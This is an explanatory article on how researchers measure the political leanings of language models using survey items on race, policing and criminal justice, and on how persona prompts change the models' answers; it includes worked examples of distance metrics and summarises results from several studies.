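# Political leanings in language-model survey answers, and how personas change them on racial justice and criminal justice reform

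## How attitude surveys are put to language models

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since the early 2020s, political scientists and computer scientists have given these models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and compared their answers with people's. When they aren't told whom to answer as, most models give answers closer to those of US Democrats than to those of Republicans, and a consistent tendency of this kind is called a tilt.

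Researchers make this comparison for two practical reasons. Many people now ask chatbots about politics, and a political leaning in the model could affect the answers they get. Some researchers also hope to save money on polling by having a model answer under hundreds of different identities and treating the results, called a silicon sample, as if a sample of people had given them. Race and criminal justice are a hard test for both purposes because Americans divide over them by party and by race, and the two divisions do not match.

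### From training to an answer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. The model at this stage, called a base model, only assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word) given the text so far. If it receives a survey question, it may answer, or it may continue with another question, since questionnaires in its training text often list one question after another.

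Developers then tune the model, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. Tuning turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes declines requests. Nearly all the language models the public uses have been tuned.

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives a model. In a survey study, it contains a survey item, which is a question with a fixed set of answers taken from a poll of people, and usually an instruction about how to reply. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method with 43 models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. One of their items was a proposal for a national registry of police officers investigated or disciplined by their departments for misconduct. They prompted the model to pretend to be a US voter taking part in a survey and to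 reply with a single word, "Support" or "Oppose".

One word is not much to go on, and researchers have two ways of getting more out of it.

Researchers can directly read the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate word before it produces one. If "Support" has 0.80, "Oppose" has 0.15 and all other words share the remaining 0.05, leaving out the other words and rescaling gives 84 per cent support and 16 per cent oppose. Some studies instead report the log odds, the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, which here is ln(0.80/0.15), or about 1.67. Zero means an even split, and a negative number means that "Oppose" is more likely. Log odds are useful when answers are lopsided, because they show a move from 98 to 99 per cent as a larger change than a move from 50 to 51 per cent.

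The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the replies. Out of a hundred replies from the same model, roughly 80 would be "Support", give or take about four by chance, and roughly 15 would be "Oppose". Leaving out the rest again gives about 84 per cent support. Counting is often the only choice, because many companies do not show their models' probabilities. Also, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of "Support" depends on what it has written so far, so no single reading of that probability is enough.

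The result of counting replies depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model takes the most likely token every time, or very nearly, so all hundred replies would be "Support" and the 16 per cent would disappear. Aldahoul and colleagues ran their main comparison at temperature zero because they wanted one stable position for each model, like a legislator's single recorded vote on a bill, and repeated runs agreed almost perfectly. In a separate comparison of base and tuned models, they ran each model five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first, then kept the most common answer. Both designs are reasonable for placing a model on a political scale, but neither can show how spread out its answers are.

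The 84 per cent describes the replies of one program to one prompt, whereas in a poll it would mean that 84 people in a hundred support the registry. Researchers have to test whether the spread in a model's replies resembles disagreement among people.

### One item, three prompts

A model's answer depends on the text around the survey item. Three kinds of prompt recur in this research, and the registry item can illustrate each (the wording is invented).

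| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | "Do you support or oppose a national registry of police officers disciplined for misconduct? Reply with one word." |
| Persona prompt | "Answer as a 45-year-old Black woman who is a Republican. Do you support or oppose a national registry of police officers disciplined for misconduct? Reply with one word." |
| Asker cue | "I'm a conservative and a retired police officer. Do you support or oppose a national registry of police officers disciplined for misconduct? Reply with one word." |

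A default prompt contains no demographic identity and no information about the person asking. A persona prompt gives the model an identity to answer as. An asker cue describes the person asking but doesn't specify whom the model should answer as. The last two are easy to confuse because both may contain the word "conservative", but a change of answer means something different in each. If a Republican persona opposes a reform and a Democratic persona supports it, the model may be reproducing a difference between real groups. If the model gives its own opinion and that opinion changes when the asker is a retired officer, it is adjusting to its audience.

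Persona prompts also let researchers change "Republican" to "Democrat" while keeping the age, race and sex the same. The resulting change in the answer is the persona effect of party.

The voter role that Aldahoul and colleagues used still counts as a default prompt because "a U.S. voter" specifies no party, race or age, but it is an instruction. They argue that a language model has a "family of conditional response distributions", one for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single hidden ideology to measure. On that view, a default answer is the model's answer under one common condition, and is no more its real opinion than its answers under other conditions. It interests people mainly because so many users use the model under similar conditions.

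Persona prompts can run to several pages, like the one reproduced in full on the project page *LLM Validation Experiment Results*. The experiment used 200 respondents from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to predict each person's answers to three questions on crime from their answers to about 46 questions on other subjects. One version also included gender, age and education. The opening instruction casts the model as a political analyst, so it predicts the person's answers rather than answering as that person. Studies of silicon samples use both forms.

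The example prompt describes a white woman with some college education, and it contains mistakes. It gives her age as −3, which is the code ANES (2026) uses for information withheld from the public file. The line on trust in the news media has a heading in which 1 means a great deal of trust, but in the scale beneath it 1 means none. Errors like these occur when a script turns a data file into sentences. A human interviewer would notice an age of −3, but a model will usually answer anyway, and its answer will not show that the prompt was wrong.

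### The benchmark surveys

Researchers need data on Democrats' answers to tell whether a model answers like a Democrat. Most of the human data for such comparisons comes from three large American surveys.

ANES has studied elections since 1948. For 2024 it interviewed people between 3 August and election day, 5 November, and recontacted them between 7 November and 17 February 2025. Excluding a group shared with another survey, the first round reached 5,521 people: 1,042 in a new sample recruited for interviews in person, 2,308 in a new sample recruited mainly for the web, and 2,171 who had already taken part in 2016 and 2020. The median interview lasted 63 to 93 minutes, depending on the sample, which is long enough to ask about race, punishment and protest in one sitting. The response rate was 33.4 per cent for the new in-person sample and 37.7 per cent for the new web sample, so analysts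 have to weight the answers to represent adult citizens.

When ANES released the data again in May 2026, it corrected twelve variables in which it had misapplied the random reversal of the answer options. Such an error can turn agreement into disagreement, so anyone who had compared a model's answers with the older file would have mistaken the survey's error for the model's. The questions on urban unrest, the death penalty and crime spending discussed below are not among the twelve.

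The Cooperative Election Study (CES) favors a large sample over depth. It interviews about 60,000 people online in an election year, enough to give usable figures for groups such as Black Republicans, very few of whom are reached by ANES. Most of its policy questions ask whether the respondent supports or opposes a short proposal, which suits a model's one-word reply.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, runs the American Trends Panel (ATP). It recruits members mainly by post from random home addresses and sends them questionnaires on changing subjects over several years. The panel's questions therefore cover far more subjects than either election study, and the answers are broken down by party, race, religion and education.

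Many of the same papers also use the Political Compass Test, a website that places people on an economic axis and a social axis based on their responses to 62 propositions, one of which concerns the death penalty. Each proposition has four possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with no neutral option. Unlike the attitude surveys, the test has no representative sample of people to compare a model with. It can place a model in the "libertarian left" quarter of a chart, but it cannot show whether the model is closer to Democrats or to Republicans on any item, or how many real voters share its position.

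### The items on race, policing and punishment

The best-known item set on race is the racial resentment scale. Respondents say how far they agree or disagree with four statements, which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. Irish, Italian, Jewish and other minorities overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and Black Americans should do the same without special favours.
2. Generations of slavery and discrimination have made it difficult for Black Americans to work their way out of the lower class.
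3. Over the past few years Black Americans have got less than they deserve.
4. If Black Americans would only try harder, they could be just as well off as white Americans.

Agreeing with the statements on special favours and on trying harder raises the score, while agreeing with those on slavery and on getting less than deserved lowers it. This mixture guards against people who agree with whatever they hear. It also matters for models, because a model that strongly agreed with all four statements would score exactly in the middle and look moderate.

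Researchers also use the scale to study topics other than elections. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) compared people's scores from the 2018 CES with their recorded viewing. They treat the scale as a measure of hostility towards Black people, but other scholars dispute this because the statements also touch on beliefs about effort and government help.

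The ANES question on urban unrest combines policing and race in a single choice. It asks for the best way to deal with unrest and rioting, on a scale from 1, where the priority is to solve the problems of racism and police violence, to 7, where it is to use all available force to maintain law and order, whatever the results. Respondents may also say that they haven't thought much about it. An older version, which the data page *Urban Unrest Respons* reproduces, had "poverty and unemployment" where the 2024 version has racism and police violence. A person who blames riots on joblessness but not on the police could choose 1 on the old scale and 5 on the new one. Comparisons between model and human answers therefore have to use the same version for both.

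In another ANES item, respondents say whether they favour or oppose the death penalty for people convicted of murder, and then how strongly, which gives a four-point scale from "favor strongly" to "oppose strongly". In a further item, they say on a five-point scale whether federal spending on dealing with crime should increase, decrease or stay the same.

The CES policing items are more concrete. The 2022 survey had eight:

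- end mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent drug offenders
- require police to wear body cameras
- put 10 per cent more police on the street, even at the expense of other services
- put 10 per cent fewer police on the street and spend more on other services
- ban chokeholds
- create the national misconduct registry
- end the programme that sends surplus military equipment to police departments
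- let people sue officers who recklessly disregard their rights

Aldahoul and colleagues used these eight as a separate policing topic for 2022. For 2024 they report police and gun control together, so the two years can't be compared on policing alone.

### What people answer

The parties differ as expected on most of these items. Republicans score higher than Democrats on racial resentment, place themselves closer to the end of the unrest question that favors force, and support the death penalty more. White respondents score higher on racial resentment than Black respondents.

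The size of the gap varies a great deal, however, and a gap between averages can hide large minorities. When the Pew Research Center asked about the death penalty for murder in April 2021, 77 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican favoured it, against 46 per cent on the Democratic side. By race, 63 per cent of white adults, 56 per cent of Hispanic adults and 49 per cent of Black adults favoured it. So nearly half of Democrats and of Black adults gave the answer that a casual observer would call conservative. A model that had every Democratic persona oppose the death penalty would get the direction of the party gap right but leave out the many Democrats who favour it.

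Aldahoul and colleagues placed CES respondents on a scale for each topic, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. In 2022 the median voter scored 0.43 on policing, 0.26 on abortion and 0.14 on climate. A model that answers like a strong Democrat is therefore fairly close to the median voter on climate but much further away on policing.

The separate questions about crime and police also do not fall neatly on a single left-to-right scale. The same study used a standard statistical method to find the one dimension that best summarises respondents' answers to 46 CES questions. That dimension accounted for 32 per cent of the variation, which is a lot for a single dimension but leaves about two-thirds unexplained.

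Some reforms draw support from across the political range. Police Magazine reported that most residents of Portland, Oregon, wanted police to wear body cameras, regardless of their political views, and that most also wanted more officers. The poll deserves some caution because it came from a campaign group whose founders were arguing for both. If a proposal does have such broad support, a survey item about it can hardly separate a Democratic answer from a Republican one, and a model's support for it doesn't show a political leaning.

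People also want things that tend to be opposed in political argument. In Verasight's *Half of Americans want police funding increased* (2024), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 51 per cent wanted more money for the police, 33 per cent the same amount and 16 per cent less. Some supporters of any reform that a majority backs must therefore also want more police funding. If 60 per cent of the same adults backed a reform, at least 11 per cent would have to want both, since 60 and 51 add up to 111.

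The same combination is common among Black Americans. In the summer of 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Gallup asked Black adults how much time they wanted police to spend in their area. Sixty-one per cent said the same amount as now, 20 per cent said more and 19 per cent said less. Black Americans were also the group most likely to say then that policing needed major changes.

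A poll in Detroit, where roughly three-quarters of residents are Black, found similar views. Residents said by nine to one that they would feel safer with more officers on the street, according to Police Magazine. They rejected the slogan "defund the police" by three to one. But a third said that Detroit police used force when it wasn't necessary, and Black men reported high rates of racial profiling. Violent crime was rising at the time, which may have increased the demand for patrols.

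The ANES respondent in the prompt above put herself at 2 on urban unrest, close to the end that stresses racism and police violence. She opposed the death penalty, though not strongly, and wanted federal spending on crime increased a lot. GPT-4o-mini predicted 4 on unrest, mild support for the death penalty and no change in spending, which is roughly what one would guess for a moderate with no firm views. One case is not enough to judge how well such predictions work in general, but she is an example of the kind of person a single political label describes badly.

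The unrest question puts addressing racism and police violence at one end of its scale and using force at the other. Someone who wants both reform and a strong police response to riots can therefore only choose the middle, alongside people who want neither. The CES items avoid this problem because respondents can support body cameras and more officers separately.

People's answers also change with the text around a question. The Cato Institute's *Talking About Police, Reform, and Race* describes a November 2015 survey in which a random half of respondents read that some people consider the justice system unfair to African Americans and Hispanics. All respondents then said whether the system was too harsh, too lenient or about right. The extra sentence moved the average answer from "about right" towards "a little too harsh". It affected very liberal respondents most and very conservative ones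 little, which widened the gap between them. The figures are old, but wording still matters when models are compared with people. If a prompt mentions racial bias and the original poll did not, the poll's respondents answered a different question from the one the model received.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Comparing a model's answers with a party's requires a measure of how far apart the two sets of percentages are. Comparing only the most popular option in each is crude. Comparing the percentages option by option is better, but it ignores that "favor strongly" is closer to "favor not strongly" than to "oppose strongly".

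The Wasserstein distance takes account of the order. Picture each group's answers as heaps of sand on the options. The distance is the least amount of carrying needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how many steps it travels. Here is an invented item with four ordered options, where option 1 is the most favourable to reform:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
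|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Matching the model's answers to the Democrats' requires moving 20 percentage points away from option 1, ten of them one step to option 2 and ten of them two steps to option 3. The total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 30 point-steps, or 0.30 if the shares run from 0 to 1. Dividing by three, the most steps possible on this scale, puts the result between 0 and 1 and gives a normalised distance of 0.10.

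For larger differences it is easier to work with running totals. With K options, add up the share of answers at or below each option for both groups, take the absolute difference at every option except the last, sum the differences and divide by K − 1:

W = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (K − 1), with k = K

The model's running totals are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and the Republicans' are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The differences are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.35, which sum to 1.55. Dividing by three gives a distance of 0.52. The model's distance from the Democrats is only 0.10, so it is much closer to them on this item. A model has a tilt if the same pattern recurs over many items.

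The distance can mislead because it does not show direction. The model in the table is more favourable to reform than the Democrats are. A model that answered 40, 25, 25 and 10 per cent would be less favourable than the Democrats, but its distance from them would also be 0.10. Average positions on the scale from 1 to 4 do show the direction. The Democrats average 1.75, the model in the table 1.45 and the alternative model 2.05.

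The method also assumes that the steps between answer options are equal, so that moving from strong to mild support counts as much as moving from mild support to mild opposition. The result depends too on how the researcher gets answers from the model. At temperature zero, the model in the table would choose option 1 every time. Its distance from the Democrats would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, and its distance from the Republicans from 0.52 to 0.67, without any change in the model itself.

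## What models answer when given no demographic persona

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with members of the American Trends Panel. They gave each model 1,498 questions from 15 of the panel's polls, showing it only the question and its options. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer probabilities and the answers of the whole panel and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Southerners and people aged 65 or over. Their agreement score was one minus the normalised distance, averaged over all questions, so a score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

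None of the models, which came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, matched the American public's opinions well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The scores by ideology show which way the models leaned. In the table, ada and davinci are OpenAI base models, and text-davinci-003 is a later model that the company tuned on human preferences.

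| Ideology of respondents | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and furthest from the very conservative. Its best and worst scores differed by 0.06, which is less than a fifth of the distance between adjacent answers on a four-option question. Both base models were closest to moderates, as was AI21's tuned model.

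Liberals were the group text-davinci-003 matched best, but ada matched them better. This is because text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option for most questions, and liberals don't agree that much. Suppose 45 per cent of liberals choose option 1, 30 per cent option 2, 15 per cent option 3 and 10 per cent option 4. A model that always chooses option 1, their most common answer, scores only 0.70, while a model that spreads its answers evenly over the four options scores 0.80. Some of the base models' higher scores may come from this kind of spreading, so they are weak evidence that base models reflect the views of moderates.

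Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation for text-davinci-003 by adjusting each group's answers so that nearly everyone in the group gave its most popular answer. The model's answers were closer to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates than to their real ones. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 per cent.

The leaning of text-davinci-003 also varied by subject, and on religion it was closer to conservatives. Across 23 topics, the group it matched best on a topic was also its best match overall only 57.5 per cent of the time, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. A model's average leaning is therefore a poor guide to its answers on any one subject, including policing.

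### Forty-three models beside American voters

All nine of those models were released by March 2023, and developers have since replaced them many times. The broadest comparison of recent models is in the 2026 version of the paper by Aldahoul and colleagues, who asked 43 models 46 CES questions. They used principal components analysis to place the models and 60,000 survey respondents on a single scale.

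This method turns a person's answers to dozens of items into one number. Each answer first becomes a number, say 1 for support and 0 for oppose, and each item gets a weight. A person's score is the weighted sum of their answers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₆x₄₆

Here x is the answer to an item and w is its weight. The method sets the weights to spread people's scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one so that the scores can't grow without limit. If people who want to ban assault rifles also tend to want stricter climate rules, both items get large weights because they separate the same groups of people. An item whose answers are unrelated to the answers on other items gets a weight near zero.

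The method is not given anyone's party. It places Democrats and Republicans far apart because so many of the answers differ by party. The models barely affect the weights because there are only about forty of them among 60,000 people.

On the resulting scale, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. All 41 models that Aldahoul and colleagues placed on it had negative scores, on the Democratic side. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 27B were among those well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The least liberal were two Anthropic models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Even these three were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, and to the left of the average woman in the survey.

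The tilt varied by issue. On the single-issue scales, about half of the models' positions were left of the average strong Democrat (below 0), and only about 3 per cent were right of the average strong Republican (above 1). Of the 39 models with usable results, 35 were left of strong Democrats on healthcare and 36 on government spending. Thirty-two models had exactly the same healthcare score, which suggests they gave identical answers. On gun control and immigration, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

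A position to the left of the average strong Democrat is less extreme than it sounds, because strong Democrats disagree with one another and their average includes some conservative answers. If 80 per cent of them give the liberal answer to each of eight items, a model that gives the liberal answer to all eight will land to the left of their average, even though each of its answers matches the majority's. The models in this comparison gave one fixed answer per item, so they could easily land to the left of the average.

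The instruction to "pretend you are a U.S. voter" is itself a minimal persona, even though it names no party, age or race. If a model took it to mean a typical voter, one might expect an answer near the median voter's position of about 0.3, but most models were well to the left of that.

But a model that must give one answer for an unspecified voter does best by giving the majority's answer. When most voters support a liberal proposal, a good guess about an ordinary voter is the same as a liberal opinion. This could explain some of the tilt, but not answers that only a minority of voters give. Leaving out the instruction changed most models' answers little, but several of Google's Gemini models then gave few answers or none.

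### The same models beside legislators and judges

Aldahoul and colleagues also told the models to vote as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions put to Congress since 2007, and to rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The researchers then estimated positions from patterns of agreement, placing a model close to a politician if the two often voted the same way.

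Here the models looked more moderate. On the main party dimension in Congress, their positions spanned nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. On the Supreme Court scale, every model was to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and the retired justice Anthony Kennedy, and a few were more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson. Still, most models agreed with Republican and Democratic appointees at similar rates, partly because many of the court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

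The order of the models from most to least liberal changed too. Phi 3.5 MoE was one of the least liberal models when compared with voters but one of the most liberal when compared with legislators. Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo moved in the opposite direction, but its position deserves little weight because it gave few usable answers when the researchers slightly reworded the survey prompt. A model that applied one ideology to every task would have kept roughly the same rank.

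One reason for the difference is that a survey item states a policy plainly, while the description of a bill or court case often gives little sign of which side is liberal. If a model can't tell, its votes will split between the two sides and average out near the middle.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured this scatter in the survey answers by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance. The variance is 0 when every answer falls on one side and 1 when they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82 per cent of answers on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the median voter was at 0.79, or about 73 per cent on one side. For court cases, the researchers coded whether a model sided with the Republican or the Democratic appointees, and the median variance was 0.99, almost an even split.

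The models may therefore look moderate compared with the justices more because of scatter than because of centrist positions. Scatter explains less of the result for Congress, where the variance was 0.66. The survey is clearer evidence of a tilt because its items show which policy a model chooses.

### Policing

The models agreed much less closely on the eight policing items from the 2022 CES than on healthcare. The table gives the position of each of the 39 models, with the median voter at 0.43.

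| Position | Models |
|---|---|
| To the left of the average strong Democrat | Qwen 3.5 35B (−0.63); GLM 5 Turbo (−0.61); Phi 4 (−0.55); DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 27B and Nemotron 3 120B (−0.52); GPT-5.4 Nano and Mistral Small 2603 (−0.21); GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Phi 3.5 Mini (−0.20); Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (−0.18) |
| Between the average strong Democrat and the median voter | GLM 4 32B and Llama 3.1 8B (0.10); Falcon 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.12); Nvidia Nemotron (0.13); Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.19) |
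| Close to the median voter | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4, Gemma 3, Gemma 9B and Llama 4 Scout (0.44); GPT-5.4 Mini (0.50) |
| Well to the right of the median voter | Mistral Small 2409 (0.81); Mistral Large (0.84); DeepSeek Chat V3.2 (1.11); Calme 3.3 3B (1.22); Phi 3.5 MoE (1.45) |

The median model of the 39 scores 0.12, so models tend to lean towards Democrats on policing as well. But 11 models are at least as conservative as the median voter, and three of those are more conservative than the average strong Republican.

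Some of these exceptions were liberal on almost everything else. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.84 on policing but 0.06 or lower on gun control, immigration, abortion, healthcare, climate and spending. Calme, a small model, scored 1.22 on policing and no higher than 0.43 on any other issue. Phi 3.5 MoE, by contrast, was also to the right of strong Republicans on gun control.

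A model's developer is a weak predictor of its position. DeepSeek Chat V3.2 was more conservative than the average strong Republican, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The two versions of Mistral Small also differed, by about one point.

However, these positions are coarse because they rest on eight yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o and Phi 3.5 MoE are almost two points apart, so even if they disagreed on all eight items, each disagreement would account for about a quarter of a point on average, and more if they disagreed on fewer. A single answer could therefore account for the difference between a model at 0.12 and one at 0.44.

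A position also doesn't show which answers produced it. A model could reach the middle by supporting both police reforms and more officers, as many Americans do, or by rejecting both. Aldahoul and colleagues print individual policing answers from only one model, Mistral Nemo, which opposed the national misconduct registry and opposed ending transfers of surplus military equipment to police. Both answers are conservative, but the researchers excluded Mistral Nemo from their issue comparison, along with other models that gave unstable answers, refused often or tended to pick whichever option came first.

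The 2024 results make the exceptions harder to interpret. On that year's six-item topic combining policing and gun control, most models were to the right of the median voter. Nearly half of the models were at 0.72, while the median voter was at 0.08. Mistral Large was now at −0.28, to the left of the average strong Democrat.

The gun items may have produced this pattern, and a median based on six yes-or-no items can shift a lot when a few voters change one answer. Mistral Large's conservative position on the 2022 items is therefore not reliable evidence of how it answers criminal justice questions in general.

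### Race and criminal justice in conversation

Race is not one of the eight issue areas in the 2022 comparison, so these survey results don't show how the models would answer the racial resentment scale without a persona. Aldahoul and colleagues did look at race in real conversations. They gave five newer models political questions that American users had asked ChatGPT. Three other models judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They had complete judgements for 883 conversations.

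Most replies were neutral. ChatGPT's original replies, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were liberal in 12.8 per cent of cases and conservative in 6.5 per cent, a net liberal lean of 6.3 percentage points. The newer models all leaned further in the same direction:

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |
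| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |

Criminal justice reform, racial justice and abolition of the death penalty were among the topics where the newer models' replies differed most from the original ones. On these topics the judges usually called the original reply neutral and most of the newer ones liberal. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 32B were the most liberal on criminal justice. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about as liberal as those two on that topic, though it leaned conservative on war and surveillance.

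The result for Mistral Large 3 does not necessarily conflict with Mistral Large's conservative position on the 2022 policing items, because the two tests call for different kinds of answers. A reply to a user who asks why prisons are overcrowded, for example, can stress unequal treatment without taking a position on the number of police.

The results on single topics are tentative because each topic had few conversations (war and the military had 90, for example) and the judges were language models. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge was GPT-4o, whose survey answers were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. If it rated mildly liberal replies as neutral, the figures understate the liberal lean.

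A lean in a model's replies doesn't necessarily change its users' minds. In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on policing, gun control, immigration and taxes, most of them after chatting with a model for three minutes. People moved towards the side the model was instructed to argue for, but when it had no such instructions, the researchers found no movement towards its measured position. They had decided in advance on the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, and they could rule out an effect that large.

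### Which side's arguments a reply contains

Human readers also see a political lean in chatbot replies. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' replies to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' replies as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), raters compared replies without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A short instruction telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant raters saw, especially among Republicans.

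In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six models that counted the arguments in each reply. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of replies that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
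| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Two of these companies had presented their models as alternatives to liberal chatbots. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", and Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking, "anti-woke" model. Grok gave more replies with only right-leaning arguments than any other model in the test, but even more of its replies contained only left-leaning arguments. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, based on political quizzes given to seven chatbots, found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

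The Post limited replies to 30 words, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's article. The limit leaves little room for both sides of an argument, but it can't fully explain the one-sided replies, because Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

AInauten News reports that the Post's questions drew on the research from Dartmouth and Stanford. The percentages are consistent with there having been 30 questions. If so, Claude's 43 per cent and Grok's 40 per cent differ by only one reply, so their order means very little. GPT-5.5 and Gemini would differ by 22 replies.

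A model can describe both sides of a dispute and still favour one when it has to choose, so the share of one-sided replies measures something different from survey answers. A reply that a journalist counts as balanced can also be a missing answer in a survey. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test, but Aldahoul and colleagues had to leave it out of their issue comparison because it hardly ever chose between "Support" and "Oppose".

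Some of the measured political lean also comes from how positions are classed as left or right. The Decoder notes that a right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus on some of the topics, so a model that left it out might be giving an accurate answer.

That objection doesn't apply to the death penalty, which is a question of values. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against it. Most Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup, so a reply that argues only against it leaves out the majority view.

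## How a persona prompt changes an answer

The replies and survey answers above came from prompts that didn't ask the model to answer as a person of a particular party, race or age. When a prompt does, the same model can answer very differently, and silicon samples depend on this.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized the use of persona prompts to simulate survey respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote short first-person descriptions of people, had a language model answer as each one, and compared the results with US survey data, including ANES. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) credit the paper with launching this method, known as silicon sampling, and showing that such prompts can reproduce aggregate patterns in political surveys.

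Personas can match a group's overall answers without matching those of its individual members. If 70 of 100 real Democrats back a reform and 70 of 100 Democratic personas do too, the shares match even if many personas answer differently from the people they represent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured this difference using 14,000 personas, each built from one respondent to the European Social Survey. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for each profile, but only 0.28 with the actual respondent's answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

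### From traits to a simulated population

The researcher first chooses the persona's traits. Most studies use country, gender, age and education, and some add income, ideology, marital status or employment, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also points out that finer categories contain fewer respondents. A survey of 5,000 people may include only a handful of Black Republican women in their forties, too few to show how such women usually answer.

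Adding traits to a persona does not always help, and the choice of traits matters. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave six models personas with five traits each and had them predict answers to four American and German surveys. The predictions matched the real distribution of answers better when the researchers picked the traits that correlated most with people's answers to the question than when a model picked them. Picking traits by correlation requires data from people who have already answered the same question or a similar one.

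Personas also worked better on divisive questions than on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Without personas, the reverse was true. This makes sense because a model that always gives the majority's answer is nearly right when 95 per cent of people agree and badly wrong when only 55 per cent do. Most questions on race and policing are divisive.

The researcher writes a persona's traits into a prompt, adds the survey item, records the model's answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of personas. Many studies give each persona the traits of one real respondent, so the personas have the same mix of traits as the survey sample. If that mix differs from the population's, the researcher has to weight the answers.

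Suppose 90 per cent of liberal personas, 60 per cent of moderate ones and 30 per cent of conservative ones support a reform, with equal numbers of each. The plain average is 60 per cent. If the population is 30 per cent liberal, 30 per cent moderate and 40 per cent conservative, the weighted average is 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 57 per cent.

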